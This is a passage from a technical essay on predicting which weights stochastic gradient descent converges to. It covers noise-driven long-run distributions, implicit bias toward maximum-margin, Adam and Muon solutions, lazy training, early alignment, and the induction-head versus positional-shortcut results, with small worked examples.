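Real gradient noise may be close to Gaussian when batches are large. In *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021) argue that the noise has finite variance for the usual activation functions and losses if the data have finite fourth moments, so its average over a batch approaches a Gaussian as the batch grows. Other researchers had measured noise with far more extreme values, which Wu and colleagues attribute to small batches. The assumption that the noise is the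 same everywhere is less realistic, and they conclude that the distribution of the weights deviates from the Gibbs formula.

### The cost of a path

In *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) derived a more general version of the formula. They assume that the loss is smooth, that it grows without limit as the weights move away from the origin, and that its stationary points form a finite number of connected pieces. They also assume that the noise has mean zero, no very heavy tails and some variance in every direction at every point, and that, far from the origin, the gradient is strong enough compared with the noise.

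Their method assigns every path the weights might take a number called the action, and a run follows a path with probability roughly exp(−action/η). For uniform Gaussian noise, a path with velocity v adds |v + G|²/(2σ²) to its action per unit of time, where G is the gradient and a unit of time is 1/η steps. Moving straight downhill (v = −G) adds nothing. The most likely way to climb is to retrace the downhill path in reverse (v = G). This adds 2|G|²/σ² per unit of time while the loss rises by |G|², so a climb of height Δf has a total action of 2Δf/σ². With η = 0.001 and σ² = 1, a climb of 0.05 has a probability of about e^−100, which agrees with the crossing time above.

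Each connected piece of stationary points then gets an energy, which measures how hard it is to reach from all the others. The energy is the lowest total difficulty of any network of one-way routes that leads from every other piece to this one. With two wells, the energy of the first is the difficulty of climbing out of the second, so a well has low energy if runs easily leave the other well.

Azizian and colleagues proved four results for sufficiently small step sizes:

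- The long-run share of time that SGD spends near a piece with energy E is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η).
- For every saddle or local maximum, there is some minimum near which SGD spends exponentially more time. Unlike the saddle-avoidance theorems of the previous section, this does not require strict saddles.
- The share of time spent away from all stationary points is exponentially small.
- SGD concentrates on the pieces with the lowest energy, which may not have the lowest loss.

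These results describe the invariant measures that Zhang and colleagues left unspecified, though under stronger assumptions. For uniform Gaussian noise the energy is 2f/σ² plus a constant, which gives back the Gibbs formula. (The proof cuts off the extreme tails of the Gaussian.)

The team illustrated the theorems on Himmelblau's function, a standard two-variable test surface with four minima, four saddles and a local maximum. They took 1,000 samples of SGD with a step size of 0.01 and a horizon of 20,000 iterations, and plotted their density alongside the theoretical one. All four minima have a loss of exactly zero, so the test can show that runs gather near minima but not whether they gather in the lower of two minima.

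### When the noise varies from place to place

In one dimension, the energy barrier to leaving a well is the sum of 2/σ² times each small rise in the loss, where σ² is the noise variance at that point. Suppose one well is 1.0 deep with a noise variance of 1, and a neighbouring well is 0.8 deep with a noise variance of 0.5. The energy barrier is 2·1.0/1 = 2 for the first well and 2·0.8/0.5 = 3.2 for the second. The weaker noise makes the second well harder to leave, so SGD spends more time there even though the loss is higher. At a step size of 0.1, it spends about e^12, or 160,000, times as long in the second well as in the first.

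A forecaster who knew the whole loss surface but not the noise would pick the wrong minimum. This can happen only if the noise differs in strength between some points with equal loss. If its variance depended only on the loss, a higher minimum would always have a higher energy, so the noise could not change the order of the minima.

Azizian and colleagues also considered a model, based on earlier experiments with deep networks, in which the noise variance grows in proportion to the loss. In their version, the noise near a minimum is also stronger in directions of higher curvature. They found a lower bound on the energy of all other stationary points relative to that minimum. The bound grows in proportion to 1/curvature but only with the logarithm of the loss at the well's edge. Under these assumptions, the share of time training spends near a minimum depends more on its flatness than on its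 depth.

### Does training last long enough?

The long-run distribution is useful for forecasting only if training gets close to it. *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the average number of steps SGD takes to reach the global minimum. Both bounds have the form exp(E/η), where E depends on the starting point, the barriers and the noise.

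Their example is a version of the three-hump camel function, which has three wells in a row. The left well is the global minimum, the runs start near the middle well, and the right well is deeper than the middle one. A run can go directly from the middle to the left, but it can also get trapped on the right first. For Gaussian noise, the average time is about

exp(2·(h − r)/(ησ²))

where h is the height of the barrier between the left and middle wells and r is the loss at the bottom of the right well. The average thus depends on the worst trap in reach, even though the direct route does not pass through it. The height of the barrier in front of the trap drops out of the formula. If it is higher than h, runs enter the trap less often, but those that do stay longer, and the two effects cancel in the average.

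The team ran SGD 500 times for each of several step sizes. The logarithm of the time grew linearly with 1/η, and a line with the theoretical slope fitted the data almost as well (R² = 0.97) as the best-fitting line (R² = 0.99). The times clustered around two values, which roughly correspond to the direct route and the detour.

We can also use the formula to find the highest barrier a network can cross in a training run of a given length. BERT's training run took one million steps, or about e^13.8. With η = 0.001 and σ² = 1, this is enough to cross barriers of up to about 0.007. A run a thousand times as long would raise this limit only to about 0.010, while a tenfold larger step size would raise it tenfold. Noise can then spread runs among shallow dips in proportion to the long-run distribution, but which deep valley a run ends up in still depends on its start and its early steps, so the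 differences between seeds would remain.

Developers also usually lower the step size towards the end of training, which makes every barrier harder to cross. Azizian and colleagues note that if the step size shrinks to zero, the distribution of the final weights depends crucially on the starting point. They know of no result that describes this distribution.

Large networks may not have deep wells to escape from. If no minimum is worse than the global one, E is zero for every starting point and the time to reach the lowest loss no longer grows exponentially in 1/η. Earlier work cited by Azizian and colleagues shows that, under some conditions, this is true of networks with at least as many units in one hidden layer as there are training examples. Narrower networks generally have bad minima, but these can be made arbitrarily shallow with hidden layers about as wide as the square root of the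 number of examples. For such networks, SGD may well reach the lowest loss in a realistic time. But the theory treats each connected set of minima as a single state, so it does not predict where on that set the run ends up. Such a set can contain many different functions, as the line of solutions in the two-weight model does.

Networks that fit all their training data also violate an assumption of both theorems. Once every example has zero error, every per-example gradient is zero, so the gradient noise is zero too. A run that reaches such a point stays there. Azizian and colleagues leave this case to future work.

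### Directions that the noise does not reach

In the two-weight model, the gradient on a training input (x, 2x) is

(w1 + 2·w2 − 1)·x²·(1, 2)

The first two factors determine how far the weights move, but the direction is always (1, 2) or its opposite, so 2·w1 − w2 never changes during training. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (0.2, 0.4), and one that starts at (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.2). For the input (1, 0), the first run outputs 0.2 and the second outputs 0.6, for every seed that only affects the order of the data. Noise can't affect which solution the run reaches here, because it has no component along the line of solutions.

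Developers could add artificial noise in all directions, but this would make the output harder to predict. The weights would wander along the line and never settle into a long-run distribution, because the loss does not grow as they do. With a noise variance of 1 and a step size of 0.02, the output for (1, 0) would have a standard deviation of about 18 after a million steps, while the average loss would stay below 0.01.

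Random errors in the training labels would not help either. They change the size of the error on an example, but the gradient still points along (1, 2).

### Does noise favour flat solutions?

Many researchers believe that SGD has a built-in tendency towards flat regions, where the loss changes little when the weights change, and that flat solutions generalise better. *SGD's Bias* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues for this tendency from how the noise varies between regions. It compares the weights to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. The grain stays longer on the cold side because molecules kick it around less there. For one weight, the post's formula amounts to an additional drift of −½·η times the slope of the noise variance, which points towards regions with less noise.

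Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that this does not hold for every kind of variation. Air molecules move through the gaps in a pile of rocks more slowly than through an open room, but at equal temperature the air is no denser in the gaps. He wondered whether it matters if the noise is evaluated at the start or at the end of a random step. johnswentworth replied with a random walk on a row of numbered states. The walker leaves state k at rate λ(k) and is equally likely to go up or down. In the long run, as many moves go from k to k−1 as the other way, so

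p(k)·λ(k) = p(k−1)·λ(k−1)

and the walker spends more time in states that it leaves slowly. Byrnes accepted this argument. It fits SGD, which computes each gradient at the weights it is about to leave.

However, this effect is small on its own. Where the loss is level, halving the noise variance only doubles the density. The factor of 160,000 in the two-well example came from the difficulty of climbing the slope out of a well. The post gives no evidence about which models have low noise, though its author suspects that modular ones do.

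When the loss is squared error, solutions with low gradient noise are often also flat. The gradient on an example is the error times the sensitivity of the output to the weights. Near zero loss, the average squared sensitivity is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For errors of the same size, flatter solutions therefore have smaller and less variable gradients.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, express such a tendency as a penalty. They look for a modified loss on which many tiny steps have the same result as one ordinary step on the original loss. To first order in the step size, it is

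f + (η/4)·(average squared length of the batch gradient)

They call the downhill force from the second term an entropic force. It comes partly from noise and partly from the finite step size, since even the full-data gradient contributes to it. The term also helps explain why Zhang and colleagues found larger gradients with smaller steps. When Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the gradient grew after they first cut the step size. The penalty is proportional to the step size η, so cutting η weakens the force that had kept the gradients small.

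The smallest multi-layer network, which multiplies its input by a and then by b, shows this force at work. Suppose that the input is always 1 and the correct output is 1, but that each label contains a fresh random error. If r is the difference between the output and the noisy label, one step changes a to a − η·r·b and b to b − η·r·a. Multiplying out shows that

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²)·old (a² − b²)

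Without label errors, r goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing. Label errors keep r fluctuating, which shrinks a² − b² towards zero. For a step size of 0.1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, a² − b² halves roughly every 7,000 steps. A run that reached a = 3 and b = ⅓ would slowly move towards a = b = 1, apart from fluctuations, and the sharpness would fall from about 9.1 to 2.

The network computes the same function at both points because ab = 1 at each. *Neural Thermodynamics* proves a more general result. Where the weights can change continuously without changing the loss on any example, the penalty removes nearly all of this freedom, except for changes such as rotations that keep the overall size of the weights constant. In networks without a penalty on the weights, the average squared gradients of different layers then become equal. This makes the final weights less dependent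 on the initial ones, but it need not affect the outputs.

It can affect them if we rebuild the two-weight model with products. Let w1 = a·b and w2 = c·d, and train a, b, c and d on the same inputs (x, 2x) with random label errors. At a zero-loss solution, the average squared gradient is proportional to

a² + b² + 4·(c² + d²)

The factor of 4 comes from the second input number being twice the first. For given w1 and w2, the smallest value of this sum is 2·|w1| + 8·|w2|. Along the line w1 + 2·w2 = 1, this value is 4 at (0, ½), 3.6 at (0.2, 0.4) and reaches its minimum of 2 at (1, 0). According to the first-order theory, a long enough run will therefore drift towards the model that copies the first number, which outputs 1 for the input (1, 0). In the original version with two direct weights, the same label errors would have no effect on this output. A forecaster therefore has to know how the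 architecture turns weights into a function, as well as how strong the noise is, to predict how noise affects behaviour on new inputs.

Comparisons between SGD and full-data gradient descent can't settle how much the randomness itself contributes to generalisation unless they control for step size and penalties. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Gess and Heydecker, 2026) cites several studies in which SGD found solutions that generalised better than those of full-data gradient descent, especially with large steps or small batches. But Ziyin and colleagues point to earlier simulations in which training on a modified loss closely approximated the original dynamics and led to similar generalisation, which suggests that an explicit penalty can replace at least part of the effect of noise. Finite steps also keep training away from sharp regions even without noise, as full-data training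 at the edge of stability shows.

### Large steps and rare jumps

The results on long-run distributions hold for small steps and noise that never vanishes. Outside these conditions, SGD can converge to a maximum of the loss. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives single-weight problems where this happens. In one, the loss on each training example is either w²/2 or −w², with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, which has its maximum at w = 0. With a step size of 1, a step on the first loss sets w to zero, and a step on the second triples it. Once w is zero, it stays there, so after 20 steps fewer than one run in a million has a non-zero weight.

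Whether a typical run converges to a stationary point depends on the factor by which each step multiplies its distance from that point. If the average logarithm of this factor is negative, the run converges, whether the point is a minimum or a maximum. A forecaster who calculated only the average of w over all runs would wrongly conclude that SGD escapes from the maximum here, because the few surviving runs grow so fast that this average grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. In this example, a typical run does escape if the step size is below 0.5.

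The avoidance theorems of the previous section don't apply, because they require shrinking steps. The noise also vanishes at w = 0, so it can't push a run off the maximum. Ziyin and colleagues point out that something similar may happen in a deep network when all weights are zero. They also construct a loss with two weights on which SGD favours sharp minima over flat ones, because the noise need not be stronger where the minimum is sharper. These examples are designed worst cases and don't show how often real training behaves this way, but they rule out a theorem that noise always leads to flatter solutions.

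Gess and Heydecker use the same average logarithm to study sudden jumps in the loss. Their main model is a linear network with one input and one hidden layer of n units. Every correct output is zero, and SGD draws one example at a time. The network's output for an input s is μ·s, so μ measures the error. While μ is small, each draw multiplies it by about 1 − ηλs², where λ measures the curvature. If ηλs² is below 2 for every example, each draw shrinks the error. If ηλs² is between 2 and 4 for the largest input, drawing that example makes the error grow.

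Suppose there are two equally likely examples, with ηλs² equal to 0.5 and 2.5. The first halves the size of the error and the second multiplies it by 1.5. The average logarithm of these two factors is about −0.14, so the error usually dies out, but a long run of the second example can make it very large first. Since 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1, the average size of the error stays constant, and the probability that the error ever grows a thousandfold is roughly one in a thousand. If it does, the loss, which is proportional to the square of the error, grows a millionfold.

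In general, the probability of growth by a factor of M falls as M^(−ϑ), and the data, the step size and the curvature determine the exponent ϑ. Such growth is far more likely than the barrier crossings with probabilities like e^−100. In one of Gess and Heydecker's examples, the probability of a large spike is still about 0.25 for a network with n = 10^12. If the average logarithm is positive, a large spike is almost certain.

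Once the error is large enough, the curvature can no longer be treated as constant, and λ drops, so the run settles in a flatter region. The paper proves that a sizeable drop in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely. In this model, SGD therefore leaves sharp minima mainly through spikes, and a forecaster could estimate their probability from the training inputs before the run. But the forecast would only be about the final sharpness, because the learned function is the same whether or not a spike occurs: the network's output goes to zero for every input once the error has died out.

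## Which of many equally good solutions gradient descent reaches

If many settings of the weights share the lowest loss, a forecaster can't predict from the loss alone which of them a run will reach, and gradient noise may not determine this either. But a training method tends to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others, a tendency researchers call its implicit bias. For a few kinds of model, they have worked out this bias exactly, so a forecaster can calculate the trained model's output on unfamiliar inputs before the run starts.

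### What training leaves unchanged

In the two-weight model trained on inputs (x, 2x), 2·w1 − w2 keeps its starting value, as the previous section showed. If we call this value k, the zero-loss condition w1 + 2·w2 = 1 gives the final weights:

w1 = 0.2 + 0.4·k and w2 = 0.4 − 0.2·k

The earlier run from (0, 0) has k = 0, which gives (0.2, 0.4) again. A run from (0.6, 0) has k = 1.2 and ends at (0.68, 0.16), where the model outputs 0.68 for the input (1, 0) instead of 0.2. Each run ends at the point on the zero-loss line nearest to its start. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that this holds for linear regression in general, with SGD as well as full-data gradient descent. A forecaster who knows only that the starting weights are random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, can still predict that the output for (1, 0) will average 0.2 with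 a standard deviation of about 0.09.

Physicists call a quantity like k conserved. Here k is the only information about the starting weights that the run preserves, and weight decay erases it. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which for SGD is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights. With the earlier penalty of 0.05·(w1² + w2²) and a learning rate of 0.02, each step multiplies k by 0.998, whichever example SGD draws, so k halves about every 350 steps. After 5,000 steps it has fallen from 1.2 to less than 0.0001, and runs from both starting points give an output of 0.199.

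The solution also depends on how the weights enter the function. Suppose w1 = a² − b² and w2 = c² − d², where a, b, c and d all start at 0.01 and are trained with small steps. The model can compute the same functions as before and still starts with w1 = w2 = 0. But the gradient for a is 2a times the gradient for w1, so a grows by a percentage at each step instead of a fixed amount. The percentage is twice as large for c because the second input is double the first. When a² has grown by a factor of 70, c² has grown by a factor of about 5,000, from 0.0001 to nearly 0.5. At that point the loss is zero and training stops, with weights of about (0.007, 0.496) and an output of 0.007 for (1, 0).

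The conserved quantities here are a·b and c·d. As the initial values shrink, the final weights approach (0, ½), the point on the line with the smallest |w1| + |w2|. Errors in the training labels would slowly pull the weights away from this point, as in the similar model of the previous section. The same data and loss can thus lead to an output of 0.2, 0.68 or almost zero, and we can predict which from the initial values and the form of the model.

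### Maximum margin

Suppose the two-weight model labels inputs by the sign of its output, and we train it with the logistic loss on x = 1 with label +1 and x = −3 with label −1. The loss on an example with label y and output f is log(1 + exp(−y·f)). Once the model labels both examples correctly, its weights keep growing forever, but the labels it assigns depend only on the direction of the weights.

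Data are linearly separable if some linear model labels every example correctly. The margin of such a model is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that full-data gradient descent on a linear model converges in direction to the largest possible margin, although neither the margin nor the size of the weights appears in the loss. The theorem requires separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail such as the logistic loss, and a step size below a certain limit. It holds for any start. After t steps the weights are

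w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights for which y·f is at least 1 on every example, and the remainder grows no faster than log log t.

Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin solution because an example's share of the gradient shrinks like exp(−y·f). As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient, and the weights end up as a weighted sum of those examples alone, which is the property that characterises the maximum-margin solution.

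In the two-weight classifier, ŵ is (0.2, 0.4). The quantity k is still conserved, but it becomes negligible as the weights grow, so the model eventually labels (1, 0) positive from every starting point. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the limiting direction generally falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. Starting from (−3, 0) with a learning rate of 0.02, the model labels both training examples correctly within 20 steps. But w1 stays negative for about 3.3 million steps, so the model keeps labeling (1, 0) negative until then, when the loss is about 0.000003. If training stopped after one million steps, as BERT's did, a forecaster who relied on the theorem would wrongly predict a positive label for (1, 0).

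Soudry and colleagues use the slow rate to explain why it can help to continue training when the loss is already tiny. Vardi cites Ohad Shamir's proof that much shorter runs achieve a large enough margin on enough of the examples to generalise well. But that result applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, which doesn't include (1, 0).

Stacking layers can change which solution gradient descent reaches, even if the network still computes a linear function. According to Vardi's survey, fully connected linear networks reach the same maximum-margin direction as a single layer, provided the loss goes to zero. In diagonal networks, where each unit feeds only one unit in the next layer, gradient descent tends to reach solutions with few non-zero weights, much as it does in the model built from squares.

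The theorems for non-linear networks are weaker. They cover homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Vardi summarises results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky showing that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a low enough loss on such a network, the loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction. The limit satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin relative to the size of the weights. Every maximum-margin solution satisfies these conditions, but so can points that aren't even local optima, and two runs with different starts may end at different KKT points. Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, aren't homogeneous, and Vardi says their implicit bias is not well understood.

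### Adam, Muon and other margins

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. In the two-weight regression model, the second gradient is always twice the first, so both weights move by the same amount. (This ignores the tiny constant Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero.) Adam therefore keeps w1 − w2 constant instead of 2·w1 − w2. From (0, 0) it goes to (⅓, ⅓), and the output for (1, 0) is 0.333 instead of 0.2. Of all the points on the line, (⅓, ⅓) has the smallest maximum weight.

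Muon, a newer optimiser that has attracted attention for training large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. In its idealised form, Muon sets all the non-zero stretch factors of the gradient matrix to one and uses the result to update the weights.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent, Adam and Muon each lead to a KKT point of a different margin problem. The problems differ in how they measure the size of the weights. Gradient descent's problem uses the sum of squares, Adam's uses the largest single weight, and Muon's uses the largest factor by which any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. The proofs for Adam and Muon assume infinitely small steps, a shrinking learning rate and a smooth network.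 They also assume that the weights converge in direction to a solution with a positive margin, which nobody has yet proved for these two optimisers.

To test the theory, Gronich and Vardi trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 2,048 handwritten digits into even and odd, using ten seeds and stopping at a loss of 10^−8. Gradient descent and Muon each achieved the largest margin by their own measure. By Adam's measure, Adam came second to Signum, a simpler method that uses only the signs of the averaged gradients. The pattern also appeared in non-smooth networks, which the theorems cover only if a further condition holds. A forecaster can therefore predict from the optimiser which kind of margin will be large. Gronich and Vardi leave open when this affects generalisation.

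The optimiser's name alone may not be enough to predict the solution, because real implementations differ from the idealised method. Muon's standard version first divides the gradient by its length plus 10^−7. Then, to save computation, it approximates the resetting of the factors with five rounds of a polynomial formula. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that for linear classifiers on separable data, this version converges to the same direction as gradient descent if the steps are small enough. As the loss goes to zero, the gradient eventually becomes much shorter than 10^−7, so Muon divides it by an almost constant number. The polynomial formula only multiplies such small inputs by another constant, so each step is an ordinary gradient step.

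Removing the constant doesn't necessarily restore the idealised result. In one of the paper's examples, the trained matrix has two non-zero entries, whose ratio is 2 under gradient descent and 1 under idealised Muon. With one round of the simplest polynomial and no constant, the ratio is about 1.57, so the solution maximises neither margin. The idealised result returns if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

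All of these theorems describe training in which the loss goes to zero. In the ImageNet run discussed earlier, the gradient's length levelled off at about 0.7, seven million times Muon's constant, so a run like that never comes near either limit.

### Networks that barely move

A different approach is to assume that training hardly changes the weights. The network's output then changes almost in proportion to them:

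f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ is the vector of starting weights, and ∇f(x; w₀) lists how fast the output for input x changes with each weight. In this kind of training, which researchers call lazy, the output is linear in the weights, though it can still depend on x in complicated ways. The rule for linear regression therefore applies, and training ends at the zero-loss solution nearest w₀.

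The trained function then follows from the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

which measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the output for x. With squared error and a single training example (x′, y), the trained network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + (K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′))·(y − f₀(x′))

where f₀ is the function before training. With more examples, matrices of kernel values take the place of the ratio. A forecaster can calculate everything on the right before the run.

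In the two-weight model the kernel is x1·x1′ + x2·x2′, and the example (1, 2) with target 1 is enough, since the others add no further condition. The kernel is 1 between (1, 0) and (1, 2), and 5 between (1, 2) and itself. With starting weights (0.6, 0), the model outputs 0.6 for both inputs, so the formula gives a trained output for (1, 0) of 0.6 + (1/5)·(1 − 0.6) = 0.68, as before.

Very wide networks are lazy if their starting weights are large enough, because each weight then has to change only slightly for the network to fit the data. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel is the same for every seed, and the seed affects the solution only through f₀.

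A network's weights also tend to change little during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing network further on a new task. Zancato, Achille and colleagues used this to predict how many steps fine-tuning would take (*Predicting Training Time Without Training*, 2020). They started from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and computed the kernel at its existing weights. They then simulated how SGD, including its noise, would change the outputs on the training images. Each task had five classes with up to 150 images each, so the simulation had to track at most 3,750 outputs instead of millions of weights. In 95 per cent of cases, the prediction was within 13 per cent of the true number of steps for full-data gradient descent and within 20 per cent for SGD. Computing the prediction was 30 to 45 times faster than training.

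This forecast was made before training, but it covered only the training loss. Zancato and colleagues also caution that the linear approximation can fail for networks trained from scratch. For squared error without noise, the approximation splits the initial error into components that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. The predicted loss curve must therefore flatten steadily, whereas the loss of a network trained from scratch can stay level for a while and then drop.

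The kernel formula fails when training changes the gradients from which the forecaster computed the kernel. In the model built from squares, if a, b, c and d all start at the same value s, the kernel is the old one multiplied by 8s². This factor cancels in the formula, so the predicted output for (1, 0) is 0.2 whatever the value of s. Training gives 0.199 for s = 1, where none of the four numbers changes by more than about 10 per cent. It gives 0.067 for s = 0.1 and 0.007 for s = 0.01. In the last case c grows seventyfold, and the trained model responds far more strongly to the second input number than to the first, which was not true at the start. Researchers call such changes feature learning.

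### Early alignment

Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, studied networks whose weights all start very small, the opposite of lazy training. These networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For a unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, training with infinitely small steps keeps a² − |w|² constant. So if |a| starts at least as large as |w|, a never changes sign.

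While the weights are small, the network's output is close to zero and the units hardly influence each other. Each unit's incoming weights turn towards one of a few directions that depend on the training data before they grow much. Boursier and Flammarion call this phase early alignment. It makes a network of many units act like one with only a few, which may be why starting from small weights tends to produce simple functions. They note that lazy training learns no features and can generalise poorly.

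Early alignment can also keep a network from fitting its training data. Suppose three training inputs, −0.9, 0 and 0.9, have targets 1, 0.1 and 1, and each unit also receives a constant second input of 1. The targets form a V, which two ReLU units can fit exactly. Boursier and Flammarion proved that if the starting weights are small enough, training on data like these converges to the best straight line instead. In this example the line is flat, so the network outputs 0.7 for all three inputs. This happens with any number of units, even infinitely many.

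Early in training, all units with positive outgoing weights that respond to any of the data turn to point in the same direction. In that direction they are active on all three inputs, so together they act as a single linear unit. Once they have fitted the line, adding a unit with a negative outgoing weight would raise the loss, whatever its direction, so the gradient never creates the second slope of the V. In an experiment with similar points, the network was still computing the straight line after two million steps.

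This doesn't contradict the theorems that very wide networks reach the lowest loss, because those assume larger starting weights, smooth units or infinitely many data points. But a forecaster would be wrong here to expect a network to fit its data because it is large, and could predict nearly everything from the size of the starting weights. When those are very small, the trained function is close to the best-fitting line with negative values set to zero, so in this example the network would output about 0.7 even for an input of 5.

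The growth phase is a race like the one between a² and c². In *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, Pinson (2026) trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart. The initial angle between a unit's incoming weights and its target direction largely predicted how large its weights became. Units that start close to their target grow sooner, and as they reduce the loss, they weaken the gradient that drives the other units' growth. The initial angle helps predict which units become important, but not what function the network computes.

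### Copying by position or by content

Language models can also reach different, equally good solutions, and in one simple case researchers have proved how the training data determine which one a model reaches. Most language models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention, a mechanism that weights the earlier tokens by their relevance to the current one. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a copying task. Each sequence has ℓ irrelevant tokens, a trigger token, the token to be copied, another ℓ irrelevant tokens and the same trigger again. The model must then output the token that followed the first trigger.

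An induction head is an attention pattern that solves this by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token after it. A positional shortcut uses only position. Because the two gaps have equal length, the second trigger is at position T = 2ℓ + 3 and the right token is always at position (T + 1)/2, so a model can copy the token there without checking for the trigger. Both methods make no errors in training, but they differ on sequences with unequal gaps, which correspond to the input (1, 0) in the two-weight model.

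Let q(ℓ) be the share of training sequences with gap length ℓ. Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio as

R = (largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ) / (sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths)

R equals 1 if all sequences have the same gap length and falls as the lengths become more varied. It is 0.27 if the lengths 3 to 8 are equally common and 0.20 for the lengths 10 to 15, so longer gaps lower R even if their range is no wider. The theorem's threshold is a constant multiple of 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. The trained model copies correctly for all combinations of gap lengths that fit into its input if R is low enough, but fails on some of them if R is too high.

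The proof tracks what a gradient step stores in the attention weights. Each gap length strengthens a separate positional link, for example from position 9 to position 5 when ℓ is 3. All gap lengths strengthen the same link from a trigger to the token after it. More variety in gap lengths therefore weakens each positional link but not the induction head. More triggers have the opposite effect, because each trigger needs its own link.

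The theorem covers a single attention layer whose input includes the identity of the previous token. Training consists of one large gradient step on each of two weight matrices, which both start at zero rather than at random values. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer using ordinary AdamW training. Its accuracy on unequal gaps again rose with the variety of the training data, but the transition was less sharp. When the models failed, they often output the token at the midpoint, which is the wrong answer that the positional shortcut gives.

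This result is the closest in this section to the forecast developers want. It uses statistics of the training data to predict which of two methods with perfect training scores the network will learn, and what mistake the worse one will make. But the theorem gives the threshold only up to a constant factor, and the researchers had to know both methods beforehand.

### Do networks prefer simple functions?

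Chris Mingard and others have argued for a broader theory, which would not need a list of candidates, that neural networks favour simple functions because these fill more of weight space. If we drew weights at random until they fitted the training data, we would mostly get simple functions, and on this view SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to the volume they fill. Networks do generalise better than their number of weights would suggest. Vardi describes double descent, in which the error on new data falls again as developers add more weights than the network needs to fit its training data.

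The volume account is exactly right for the two-weight model trained by gradient descent, but not for the same model trained by Adam. If the starting weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output for (1, 0) after gradient descent has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. We get the same figures without training if we draw random weights and keep only those on the zero-loss line. With the same starts and the same line, Adam's outputs average 0.333. The volumes are the same for both optimisers, so volume can't explain the difference. It also can't explain why the ReLU network with small starting weights fails to fit three points that its weights could easily fit.

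The volume of a function also depends on how developers encode the inputs, even though the encoding doesn't make the function simpler or more complicated to describe. Consider a single unit that receives two on/off inputs and answers "yes" if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive, with w1, w2 and b drawn from the same Gaussian distribution. If 0 stands for "off" and 1 for "on", about 55 per cent of weight space produces units that always give the same answer. If −1 stands for "off", this falls to 22 per cent. With the first encoding, a unit that copies its first input is about a sixth as likely as one that always answers "yes". With the second, the two are equally likely.

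The claim that training favours simple solutions therefore predicts nothing until someone chooses a measure of simplicity. On the line of solutions in the two-weight model, (0.2, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares, (0, ½) has the smallest sum of absolute values and (⅓, ⅓) has the smallest maximum. Each is where some training method ends up. A useful measure has to follow from the architecture, the encoding, the starting weights and the optimiser, and the forecaster has to fix it before the run. Otherwise one can call any result simple afterwards, just as one can say that any object aims to do whatever it does. The problem is worse for arguments that count possible goals. The local learning coefficient avoids it, but only by measuring the volume around a particular solution.

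In the copying task, we can compare the two solutions by counting the separate links that the attention has to store. The positional shortcut needs one for each gap length, and the induction head needs one for each trigger. If the gap lengths are all similar, R is roughly 1 divided by the number of different lengths, so the theorem also favours the induction head when lengths outnumber triggers by enough. The count is less reliable when some gaps are short, because short gaps leave stronger positional links. If the lengths start at 1 and are equally common, the number of different lengths needed to favour the induction head grows exponentially with the number of triggers.

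## How runs that differ only in chance learn different rules

The theorems on implicit bias either predict where a run ends from its starting weights or show that the starting weights hardly matter. They are less useful when the low-loss weights lie in separate valleys. A tiny difference at the start can then determine which valley a run reaches, and models in different valleys may follow different rules.

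### How a small difference grows

The network that multiplies its input by a and then by b has two valleys that correspond to the same function, but a slightly larger model has valleys that correspond to different functions. This model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2, where w1 = a·b·c and w2 = d·e·f. The correct output is 1 for the training input (1, 1) and −1 for (−1, −1), so the error is zero whenever w1 + w2 = 1. The loss is half the squared error plus a penalty of 0.005 times the sum of the squares of the six weights.

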